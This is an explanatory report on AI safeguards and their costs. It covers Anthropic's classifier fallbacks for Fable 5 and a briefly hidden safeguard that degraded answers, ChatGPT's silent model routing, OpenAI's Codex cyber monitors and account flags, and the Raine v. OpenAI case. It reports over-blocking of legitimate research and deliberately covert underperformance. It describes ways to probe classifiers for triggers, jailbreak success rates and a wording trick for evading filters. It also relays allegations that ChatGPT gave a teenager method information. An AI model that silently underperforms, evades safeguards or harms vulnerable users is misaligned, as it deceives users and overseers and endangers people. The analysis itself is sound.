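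Anthropic charges for refusals in these three categories to make it expensive to probe the classifiers with thousands of attempts. It chose these categories because it measures few false positives in them. But it counts a blocked request as a false positive only if the request falls outside the restricted area, and it deliberately restricts dual-use biology. A toxicologist with a legitimate question can therefore pay for a refusal that Anthropic counts as correct.

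When a block interrupts an answer, the customer has always paid for the input and for the text written before the block. The customer pays separately for the fallback model's answer, at that model's rate.

Changing models adds another cost, because rereading a stored conversation is cheap but the new model has nothing stored. Storing a 100,000-token conversation for Opus 4.8 costs about 63 cents, which is 1.25 times the normal input price ($5 per million tokens). Anthropic offers a credit that reduces this to the rereading price of 5 cents, a tenth of the normal price. Server-side fallback and the middleware apply the credit automatically, but a builder who writes the retry by hand has to claim it. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* limits the credit to permitted fallback models, which for Fable 5 are Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

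### How many blocks were mistakes

The launch claim, also reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, was that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. This doesn't give a false-positive rate, because the remaining sessions include justified blocks. It is also an average over people who do very different work. If 4% of sessions were about biology or security and all of them fell back, the claim would still be true, but those users would hardly ever get an answer from Fable 5 in those sessions.

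Something like this was true of biologists, because Anthropic intentionally blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* relays a report from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. He found that Fable 5 could fall back to the weaker model on the first turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The report doesn't establish the cause, but one possible explanation is files or saved memory about diseases, since the classifiers read those as well as the user's message.

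Most of these blocks came from the classifiers, not from an overcautious model. In launch tests, the model itself very rarely refused harmless prompts on topics covered by Anthropic's usage policy. Retraining the classifiers could therefore remove many false positives without changing Fable 5.

In August 2026, Anthropic revised its biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. In its own tests, Anthropic found about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology should now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

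Anthropic doesn't publish how many of the removed or remaining blocks were justified, so an 85% fall in fallbacks doesn't necessarily mean an 85% fall in mistakes. It says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no rate for harmful requests that get through. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the classifier only became more precise or also became more lenient. The update reached Anthropic's own products before other companies' cloud services, so for a time the same question could be handled differently depending on where a developer accessed the model.

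By contrast, the cyber classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report flagged harmless coding and debugging more often than the previous version, as Anthropic acknowledged when it restored access on 1 July. Fable 5.1 eased the problem somewhat in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, and that biology questions would have 85% fewer. The biology figure matches the one from August, so both may describe the same improvement.

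Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between different AI models, told Axios that his users by then wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. His business benefits when customers use several models, but his complaint is understandable, because a company that pays for Fable 5 and often gets Opus has a less predictable product than it expected, even if Opus answers well.

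Anthropic defends blocking many harmless requests by arguing that a wide safety margin around the dangerous ones also protects against jailbreaks. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only the harmless requests in that margin. Anthropic adds that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers, and that this would have helped nobody. This is a good argument for most people, who lose little when Opus occasionally answers instead. It is weaker for professional biologists, for whom Anthropic itself says Fable 5 isn't yet usable.

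Better classifiers will not be enough for legitimate researchers, because a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask the same question. Anthropic therefore checks who is asking through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, which give approved organisations access with fewer restrictions. These programs help established laboratories more than students or independent researchers, who may find it harder to qualify.

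## Models switched or weakened without notice: ChatGPT in 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026

When Claude's apps pass a blocked question to another model, they show users a notice and the new model's name. Users got no such notice in two other cases. In September 2025, OpenAI began answering some emotional messages to GPT-4o with a different model. In June 2026, Anthropic deliberately weakened some of Fable 5's answers but still labeled them as Fable 5's.

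### ChatGPT's switch away from GPT-4o

Many ChatGPT users were attached to GPT-4o, an older model with a warm, chatty style. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

Later that month, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. On 2 September OpenAI announced that it would soon send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, even if the user had chosen a different model. It said reasoning models followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

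In late September, people using GPT-4o noticed that GPT-5 was writing some of their answers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said on X that OpenAI was testing a router for sensitive and emotional topics. The router chose a model for each message separately, so a conversation could move to another model for one answer and then return to GPT-4o. Turley said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

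OpenAI had announced the policy but left users to discover each switch for themselves. Users who didn't suspect a switch had no reason to ask. Even asking might not reveal one, because the question is a new message that a different model might answer.

Users objected that they were paying for GPT-4o and had chosen it deliberately. Many said that OpenAI was treating adults like children, and that the router reacted to ordinary emotion as well as to danger. Someone grieving for a pet might want the familiar style and find the change cold. If users learn that mentioning sadness changes the model, some may also hide their sadness, and OpenAI would be less likely to notice a real crisis.

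A small label with the model's name on every answer would disclose a switch without implying that the user is in distress. A banner that implied this could embarrass users or make them stop talking, which is a reason to switch quietly. The label would avoid the problem because it would appear in the same form whether or not the router had stepped in.

OpenAI kept the router, but in early October it began sending the sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead, a faster model it had updated to respond better to distress. ChatGPT still named the active model only when users asked. Later that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company's mental health restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems, and promised to relax the restrictions. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

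### What Anthropic did to Fable 5's answers

The ChatGPT router at least gave users a normal answer from a model they could also choose and test, whereas Anthropic's hidden safeguard for Fable 5 changed how the model itself worked on certain requests.

Anthropic described the safeguard in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document published with the release on 9 June. Willison (2026) quoted the passage on his blog the next day. The safeguard applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems used to train large models or designing specialised chips. Anthropic wrote that it "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. It gave three examples of how it might limit the answers:

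- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors change the model's internal activity while it works. If $h$ stands for the numbers that represent this activity at one point, the software replaces them with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction linked to some behaviour and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of additional weights, which a company can switch on for selected requests while leaving the original model unchanged.

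The passage did not give the size of the effect. Anthropic expected little change in the model's behaviour apart from reduced effectiveness at frontier development, and said that Claude would still respond helpfully. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of these methods caused repeated reasoning failures. The company then tracked signs of apparent distress in the model and found no increase in the version it launched, but this doesn't measure how accurate the weakened answers were.

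Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations accounted for all the affected traffic and used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, at least 30% of their requests would get weakened answers. Companies that build models probably use it more than average, which would lower that share.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi applied a much higher figure of about 5% to queries about biology, cybersecurity and frontier model development together. The figure appears to come from Anthropic's launch claim about fallbacks, but the hidden safeguard did not cause fallbacks. A session with weakened answers would therefore have counted among the more than 95% without a fallback, for which Anthropic claimed that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

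Some reports also got the method wrong. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described Anthropic switching to a lesser model without disclosing the switch in its documentation, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* also described redirection to a less capable model. Anthropic's original passage contradicts both accounts. The difference matters to anyone checking the results, because a team can test Opus 4.8 separately to learn what to expect, but it could not request the weakened version of Fable 5.

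### The reversal

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that criticism began within hours of the release. It came from both AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic and supporters of open models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote on his blog Interconnects that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned".

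Anthropic's disclosure of the policy made matters worse. Its launch post listed the visible safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train another model), and promised to tell users whenever one of them caused a switch. The hidden safeguard appeared only in the system card, so a customer who read the launch post could reasonably have expected a notice every time a safeguard took effect.

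Some critics objected to the restriction whether or not users could see it. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Anthropic said it worried about speeding up developers whose safeguards might not match the risks of their models. It already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a ban does little to stop people willing to break it.

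On 10 June Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson said. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and API customers would receive a reason for the refusal. The restriction on frontier development stayed in place. Willison welcomed the notice but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals. Lambert credited the company with changing quickly but said the change did not fully restore trust.

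### Why a company might hide a safeguard

Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner.

Visible blocks help an attacker find what triggers them. If one of the 64 phrases in a request triggers a block, an attacker can remove half the phrases, see whether the block disappears, and repeat with the half that contains the trigger. Six attempts are enough to find it. Anthropic's wide safety margin for its visible classifiers makes such probing less useful but also causes more false positives.

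If the safeguard only makes answers worse, one attempt no longer shows whether it was triggered, because the model sometimes fails anyway. Suppose the model normally succeeds 80% of the time and the safeguard cuts this to 40%. An attacker would need about 20 runs of each of two wordings to have a good chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Finding the trigger might therefore take well over 100 runs instead of six.

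That would slow an attacker down, but a rival laboratory with a large budget could afford the extra runs more easily than a university group trying to find out why its results looked odd. So the secrecy might mainly confuse people Anthropic had little reason to fear. The estimate assumes a large drop in performance, though, and either group would need many more runs to detect a subtler effect.

Anthropic had warned that it expected making the safeguard visible to cause more false positives while it improved the classifiers. thezvi quoted users who said they were already changing their wording to get past the safeguards, including one who claimed to add "for safety reasons" every six words. The users may have been joking, but someone trying to build a competing model could use the same trick.

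Critics replied that people can't contest or correct for something they can't see. When a fallback is visible, users can report mistakes, and Anthropic directed them to a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button in its apps and an appeal form for API customers. With the hidden safeguard, users could have reported only a suspicion. Anthropic would also have received fewer reports of false positives, so even the company would have found it hard to check its claim that they were very rare.

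Hidden weakening can also make users doubt answers that weren't affected. thezvi posed a hypothetical in which users worried about 3% of queries when the safeguard affected only 0.03%, so they would doubt 100 answers for every one that Anthropic weakened. He concluded that a visible switch affecting ten times as many requests would do less damage, since those users would still get a good answer from Opus 4.8.

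He also pointed out that every AI company limits its models in ways users can't see, since training discourages some kinds of answers. This is a fair challenge to critics who object to any hidden influence. But training usually affects everyone who uses the same version of a model, so a benchmark can measure its effects. A safeguard that affects only selected requests can spoil one research group's work without changing the model's score on a public benchmark.

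Anthropic's argument also doesn't explain why it hid only this safeguard. People can probe a biology classifier too, and the consequences of a successful attack could be worse. Anthropic may have hidden this one because it had worked for years on classifiers for dangerous weapons but had much less experience in detecting frontier AI development. That would fit its statement that it chose the hidden approach to release the model quickly.

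Anthropic could have chosen a less secretive compromise. It could have told customers about weakened answers a week later, which would have slowed probing but still let a research team discard bad results. The delayed notice would not have helped anyone who had already acted on a bad answer. Anthropic could also have given an independent auditor a complete record of the affected requests.

### How a hidden safeguard spoils a comparison

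Suppose a team is choosing between Fable 5 and a rival, Model B. It gives each model 200 tasks, half on ordinary programming and half on training large models. Model B solves 70% of each kind, and Fable 5 would solve 80% of each without its hidden safeguard. The safeguard weakens Fable 5's answers on 60 of the model-training tasks and halves its success rate on those 60. The numbers are invented.

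| Tasks | Solved by Fable 5 as tested | Solved by Fable 5 without the safeguard | Solved by Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary programming tasks | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| 40 training tasks left alone | 32 | 32 | 28 |
| 60 training tasks weakened | 24 | 48 | 42 |
| All 200 tasks | 136 (68%) | 160 (80%) | 140 (70%) |

The team sees 68% for Fable 5 and 70% for Model B, so it chooses Model B for all its work, which is the wrong choice for ordinary programming.

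A more careful team would look at the two kinds of task separately and see that Fable 5 solved 80 of the ordinary tasks but only 56 of the training tasks. It might then use Model B for the training tasks, which would be sensible because customers could get only Fable 5's weakened answers. But the team would probably conclude, wrongly, that Fable 5 knows little about training models. It might then spend weeks trying to improve its prompts, or publish a paper that underestimates how much the newest models can contribute to AI research. According to Understanding AI, critics feared that the secrecy would prevent academics from benchmarking the model at all.

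With a visible fallback, the team could exclude the 60 marked tasks. Of the remaining 140, Fable 5 solved 112 and Model B solved 98, which gives the correct rates of 80% and 70%. In a real test, excluding tasks could introduce a different bias, because the tasks that trigger a safeguard may be harder than average. The team should also report the score for the whole product, including the fallback answers.

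Anthropic's own results show how useful the markers are. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming tasks, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard moved the rest of the task to Opus 4.8. If those trials had scored the Opus average and the others the Mythos average, Fable 5 would have scored about 86.9%. Its actual score may be lower by chance, because the safeguards triggered more often on harder tasks, or because switching models partway through lowered performance. A researcher with the trial records could investigate these explanations, because the records show which trials switched.

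The damage can be worse when a model helps run an experiment. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to write the code for a new training method, and the hidden safeguard makes the code slightly worse. The method then performs badly and the researcher abandons it. Repeating the experiment with the same code would give the same misleading result, and nothing in the data would show that Fable 5 was the cause.

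### What an auditor could still find

Anyone reviewing work done with Fable 5 in that first week needs to know which version of the safeguard was running. Anthropic said the visible fallback would arrive "starting this week", with support for server-side fallback a few days later, but gave no single time for the changeover. Its announcement covered future requests and did not offer to identify answers the safeguard had already weakened. A cautious reviewer would repeat any important test of frontier development work from those days.

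Anthropic probably had much better records than its customers. It stored Fable 5's prompts and answers for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it flagged a policy violation, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. A customer's log would show only what looked like a normal request to Fable 5 and a normal answer from it.

Anthropic also revised the system card on 11 June, and its description of the safeguards now covers only the visible fallback. Anthropic disclosed the revision in the changelog, and a later section on the model's welfare still mentions that the first version modified Claude's abilities while it ran. But the original description of the methods and the 0.03% estimate are now found mainly in other people's quotations. An auditor who saved only the current edition would have trouble explaining a strange result from 9 June.

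Hidden weakening also makes it harder to detect a model that misbehaves on its own. In the same document, Anthropic assesses the risk that one of its models might undermine research at other AI developers. An outside laboratory that found Fable 5 giving oddly poor help with its training code could not have told whether the model was misaligned or Anthropic's safeguard was working as intended. A visible fallback at least shows when Anthropic has intervened, so unexplained failures by Fable 5 are more worth investigating.

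## OpenAI's cyber safeguards in Codex: rerouting, account flags and verified users

Anthropic's fallback for Fable 5 applies to one request or, at most, one conversation. OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards for Codex, its programming agent, can also act on a whole account. A developer whose work repeatedly sets off the classifiers may get answers from a weaker model, lose access for a while or have to prove their identity.

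### The arrangement of February 2026

OpenAI introduced these safeguards on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, meaning that the model might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or find and exploit serious software flaws by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but OpenAI could not rule it out because the model had passed the threshold on all three of the company's tests. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that OpenAI also delayed full API access, which would have let customers automate the model's use at scale.

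OpenAI divides cyber requests into three classes and trained the model to treat them differently:

- The model helps fully with low-risk dual-use requests, such as educational questions about security.
- It gives a safe completion for high-risk dual-use requests, such as those about complex exploitation techniques.
- It refuses to help with harmful actions against other people's systems, such as stealing passwords, or tries to de-escalate.

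A two-stage monitor also checks prompts, answers and tool calls. A fast classifier flags anything related to cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then assigns it to a class. This resembles Anthropic's cascade, but the first stage checks only the topic, so most of a security team's work would reach the second.

OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately hard examples that experts had labelled. It caught 77.8% of the risky prompts and 88.8% of the risky answers, but only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the answers it flagged were risky. OpenAI accepted these false positives because it considered missed attacks worse. The precision could be quite different in ordinary traffic, which has easier cases but probably also a smaller share of risky ones.

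When the monitor detects high-risk activity, Codex can send the traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for Codex users, still named GPT-5.2 as the fallback in June 2026. Users rerouted from GPT-5.3-Codex can regain access by verifying their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

### Why OpenAI looks at whole accounts

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a developer preparing a fix or from someone planning a break-in. Serious attacks also take many steps. OpenAI concluded that the worst cyber risks are easier to judge from whole campaigns than from separate actions, so it tracks each account's risk over time and records strikes against the account.

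When the reasoning model flags a Codex session, OpenAI analyses it further with software and, in certain high-risk cases, has a person review it. The company may then warn the user, restrict the account's access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

This approach is useful against persistent attackers. In about ten hours, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for the monitored model that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden tasks with up to 200 attempts at each. An attacker can use all 200 attempts if a filter checks each one separately, but on a live account the failed attempts could lead to a suspension long before the 200th.

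However, the account record depends partly on the same monitor an attacker is trying to get past. OpenAI's testers found six universal jailbreaks and 132 cases that the reasoning model should have blocked but didn't. OpenAI argues that people who jailbreak the model would still face detection and enforcement. That is plausible if some of their other requests raise a flag, but an attack the reasoning model misses may not add any strikes. OpenAI would then have to learn of it another way, such as from its threat investigators or from someone who reports the jailbreak for a reward.

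### One user's flags and everyone else's access

One API account can serve thousands of people. Suppose a company sells a coding assistant built on OpenAI's API, and 200 developers each send it 500 requests a week. Suppose also that the monitor wrongly flags one request in 10,000, and that OpenAI restricts access after five flags in a week. These numbers are invented because OpenAI doesn't publish its thresholds.

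If the errors are independent, a single developer can expect 0.05 false flags a week and would reach the threshold of five about once in 400 million weeks. The company sends 100,000 requests a week and can expect ten false flags. If OpenAI counted all the company's flags together, the company would have a 97% chance of reaching the threshold in any given week from false flags alone.

OpenAI may adjust its thresholds for an organisation's size, but it still needs a way to separate the company's users. Builders can provide one by sending a safety_identifier, a field with a different value for each user. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the current guide for API customers, the identifier affects who loses access:

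| Customer's setup | What can follow one suspicious request | What can follow activity above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data retention, no identifiers | It counts towards the threshold | The whole organisation loses access |
| Ordinary data retention, with identifiers | It counts towards the threshold | Only that user loses access, after human review and warnings |
| Zero Data Retention | The API blocks it | The user or the whole organisation loses access |

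Each identifier has to belong to one person. If a customer's whole support team shares one, flags triggered by one member can still cut off the others. The company also needs to record which identifier belongs to which customer, or its staff won't know whom to contact after a restriction.

Under Zero Data Retention, OpenAI doesn't keep a customer's content. OpenAI doesn't explain why it blocks single requests from these customers, but a likely reason is that it can't read the requests later. These blocks add to account-level enforcement, so OpenAI presumably keeps some record of the flags even though it doesn't keep the conversations.

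In all these cases, the API returns an error with the code "cyber_policy". For a customer with ordinary retention, the error means that OpenAI has temporarily revoked access. For a customer with Zero Data Retention, it can also mean that the API blocked a single request. The user can carry on with other work after a single block, but a "try again" button won't help after a revocation.

The error code doesn't distinguish the two, so the builder has to look at what happens next. If the user's other requests succeed, the block was probably limited to one request. If many users get the same error within a few minutes, the whole organisation may have lost access, and the software should alert an engineer. The error can arrive partway through a streamed answer, so software that checks for errors only at the start would miss it.

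The error doesn't include an answer from another model, so developers have to provide their own fallback. Those who know Codex may not expect this, because OpenAI applies different safeguards there. A restriction appears to last seven days, since OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access back before "the 7-day period ends". A company that depends on one model could lose a week of business.

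### The faulty flags of February 2026

On 12 February, a week after the launch, a Codex user on the Pro plan noticed that the model had suddenly become much slower and felt different to work with. The user turned on Codex's logs and found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" listed as the model for a completed response, according to the Hacker News post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026).

The log was much better evidence than the change in speed, because a slow answer could also have come from GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another developer had complained that the model seemed about three times slower than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

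A bug seems to have caused some of the rerouting. According to a commenter in an online discussion, OpenAI had wrongly flagged some users for cyber abuse, the bug appeared to be fixed, and most people did not need to do anything. But a notice copied into the forum thread, apparently from OpenAI, told users to verify their identity to regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex. Both pieces of advice could be right, because the classifiers also make ordinary mistakes that no bug fix will remove. Users couldn't tell which kind of mistake had affected them, so some may have submitted identity documents to clear a flag that OpenAI was about to remove.

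Verification didn't reliably solve the problem either. The user who had found GPT-5.2 in the logs reported that the rerouting returned after verifying their identity. This is one person's report, and the cause could have been the same bug, another fault or a limit on what verification covers.

OpenAI started rerouting before it had finished the user notices. At first, only a test version of Codex's command-line tool showed a message. OpenAI said its other Codex products would show one within days and asked users to report mistaken rerouting with the "/feedback" command. It expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but the guide gives no percentage and no count of mistakenly flagged accounts.

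Users can confirm a switch by checking the logs for the name of the model that answered, but most people will never open the logs. A company that uses Codex could automate the check by comparing the model its developers requested with the one that answered. This would detect rerouting even if OpenAI's notice failed to appear, although it wouldn't show whether the flag was justified.

Users may not recognize a mistaken flag as a safety measure. In a separate incident, users complained that their Codex usage limits were running out too quickly. OpenAI reported on its status page that some of them had accounts that its abuse and fraud systems had wrongly limited. These users would more likely have suspected a billing error than a safeguard, and might have contacted the wrong support team.

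### What verification changes

Individuals apply for Trusted Access online, and companies can request it for a whole team. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user said the identity check required government identification and a selfie video. OpenAI may also ask organisations about their security work and the systems they plan to use.

Once OpenAI approves a defender, its classifiers block less of their work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* illustrates this with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. A user asks for a working demonstration of an attack on the flaw, which a security team might need to test a fix. With default access, OpenAI either flags the chat or lets GPT-5.5 offer a safer alternative, such as a tool that looks for affected versions. For a verified user,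 GPT-5.5 writes the demonstration and a vulnerable test server to run it against.

When the verified user asks GPT-5.5 to try the attack on a live website, it declines and offers to help check systems that the user owns. Trying the attack requires GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for more specialised work such as penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses). OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The tiers therefore depend on how far OpenAI trusts the user, whereas Anthropic's switch from Fable 5 to Opus gives the user a less capable model.

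Verification doesn't remove every safeguard. OpenAI still blocks malicious activity such as stealing credentials and deploying malware, and approved users who frequently ask for help with it can lose their access. Users need explicit permission to test systems they don't own. An identity check can't establish that permission because it only shows who the person is.

A verified account is also more valuable to a thief, who would gain its wider access. Since 1 June 2026, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive cyber models to turn on stronger account security. Organisations can instead confirm that their own login system resists phishing.

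OpenAI now calls two of the access levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. It ties approval for Blue to a particular person or service, organisation, project, model and product, and requires separate approval for Red. A researcher with approval in one project may therefore get flagged in another. In that case, OpenAI advises checking that the request used the approved workspace and model, then sending support the exact message, the time and the request ID.

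### The cost to defenders

Defenders spend much of their time on work that looks like an attack. Suppose one of the 200 developers in the earlier example is a security engineer who also sends 500 requests a week. The monitor flags one in 50 of her requests because they concern real vulnerabilities. She can expect ten flags a week, as many as the whole company in the earlier calculation, and has a 97% chance of getting at least five. A safety identifier keeps her colleagues from losing access because of her flags, but she can still lose her own.

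OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a relatively coarse-grained tool" and expected its monitor to flag some valuable work, so it offered Trusted Access from the first day. It also promised $10 million in API credits for defensive security work. Mistaken flags also leave OpenAI's reviewers with more harmless cases to search through, so they may take longer to find a real attacker.

Trusted Access suits established security teams, but it leaves out some legitimate users. Some people will not want to hand over identity documents to do ordinary programming. As of June 2026, OpenAI also limited approval to internal work, so a company that sells security tools could use Trusted Access to examine its own software but could not extend it to customers who wanted to examine theirs.

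OpenAI tells companies to keep approved security work in a separate organisation or workspace from the one that serves customers. This takes some effort to set up, but a separate organisation should make a security team's flags less likely to interrupt the customer product.

Complaints continued as the models improved. In July 2026, users reported in Codex's public code repository that the safeguards had interrupted both routine maintenance and authorised defensive work on their own code. These reports don't show how common the problem is. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the company's first model at that level, and says OpenAI has significantly strengthened its protections. Notebookcheck reported that these protections would also flag ordinary work, so tasks in ChatGPT and Codex might slow down, pause or stop.

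OpenAI says it made its system more robust for GPT-5.6, partly by adding classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity. That may help it catch more abuse, but it won't necessarily make the system more precise, so defenders also need to know how often the new classifiers flag legitimate work.

In the guide for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it planned to replace account-level checks with request-level checks in most cases, since Trusted Access would not suit everyone. A false positive would then affect one answer instead of a developer's whole working day. But checking each request separately could miss a campaign whose steps each look harmless. OpenAI could avoid this by rerouting only the suspicious request while still counting flags for each account, much as it already combines individual blocks with account thresholds for customers with Zero Data Retention.

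### Approving what an agent does

Even a verified user's agent can do something it has no permission to do. Suppose a hospital hires a penetration tester to examine three of its servers. The tester's agent finds a fourth server that belongs to a supplier and proposes to scan it. OpenAI's classifiers may not flag the scan, because scanning is normal for this kind of work and they have no information about what the contract covers.

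OpenAI therefore treats the approval of tool calls as a separate layer that the builder is responsible for. It advises builders to check each proposed action against the approved scope before the agent carries it out. The software should reject the scan of the supplier's server, and it should pause and ask a person if it is unclear who owns a server. OpenAI also recommends logging the agent's actions and limiting its access to files and networks independently of the approval check, so that a mistaken approval does less damage.

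Codex has its own version of these limits. By default, it runs commands in a sandbox, where the agent has no network access and can edit only the files in its workspace. Users can approve running a command outside the sandbox with full access. Trusted Access doesn't configure these settings, so a company that has passed OpenAI's checks still has to decide what its agents may access.

If the review is unavailable, OpenAI advises builders to fail closed, which means blocking the action, whereas Azure's content filter lets content through when it fails. In the hospital example, the agent would wait if the reviewing software crashed or nobody was on duty to approve the scan. A request for approval that times out therefore has to count as a refusal. Waiting might delay the tester by a few hours, but an unauthorised scan could disrupt the supplier's server.

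Failing closed does more harm if the agent is defending a network during an attack. If it needs approval to disconnect an infected computer at night and nobody answers, the attacker can keep working. The company could approve a few reversible actions in advance, such as disconnecting an office computer, and have someone on call to approve everything else.

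## Raine v. OpenAI: self-harm flags and who acts on them

OpenAI's cyber safeguards add up the flags on an account, and a user with enough of them can lose access. A self-harm flag is instead meant to get help to the user. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his ChatGPT messages and that nobody intervened. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death.

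### What the family alleges

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. According to the *First Amended Complaint* that the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, filed against OpenAI and Sam Altman, he later told ChatGPT about his anxiety and then about thoughts of suicide. He died on 11 April 2025. His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices, and sued in San Francisco on 26 August.

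The lawyers allege that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, became his closest confidant, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might have found. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image he sent, with these results:

- The software flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%.
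- The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.
- The last image he uploaded, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm.

ChatGPT's memory feature had allegedly also stored his age. The lawyers say ChatGPT's reply to the last image showed that the model had identified his intent. If so, the model caught what the moderation software missed, and neither system's output led to an alert.

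A confidence score estimates whether a text belongs in the self-harm category, not whether its writer is in danger, so it might be high for someone quoting a news report and low for someone saying a quiet goodbye. The weekly figures are also incomplete. A steady rise from two or three flags a week to 20 would give only about 210 between December and April, well short of the total, so some weeks probably had many more than 20.

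It also isn't clear how the lawyers obtained the scores. They present the scores as recorded while the chats happened, but they attribute the one for the last image to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. Someone could have run the saved chats through it after Adam Raine's death. In that case, the scores would show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but not what the company had on record at the time.

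### OpenAI's defence and the state of the case

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Its lawyers called the death "a tragedy" but argued that the full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). They said Adam had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors going back several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that they also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life.

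OpenAI also argued that Adam Raine had broken its terms of use and worked around its safety filters by disguising his intentions (The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying to find fault in everyone else, including Adam, according to PC Gamer.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December the family chose to keep only some of them sealed. The transcripts should show how often ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help and what else it told him. Causation is harder to settle, because ChatGPT could have made things worse even if he had a history of suicidal thoughts, and a long list of flags doesn't prove that an intervention would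 have saved him.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated Raine and eleven other lawsuits against OpenAI into a single proceeding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion to coordinate, which covered eight of the cases. Five of those eight, including Raine, are wrongful death claims.

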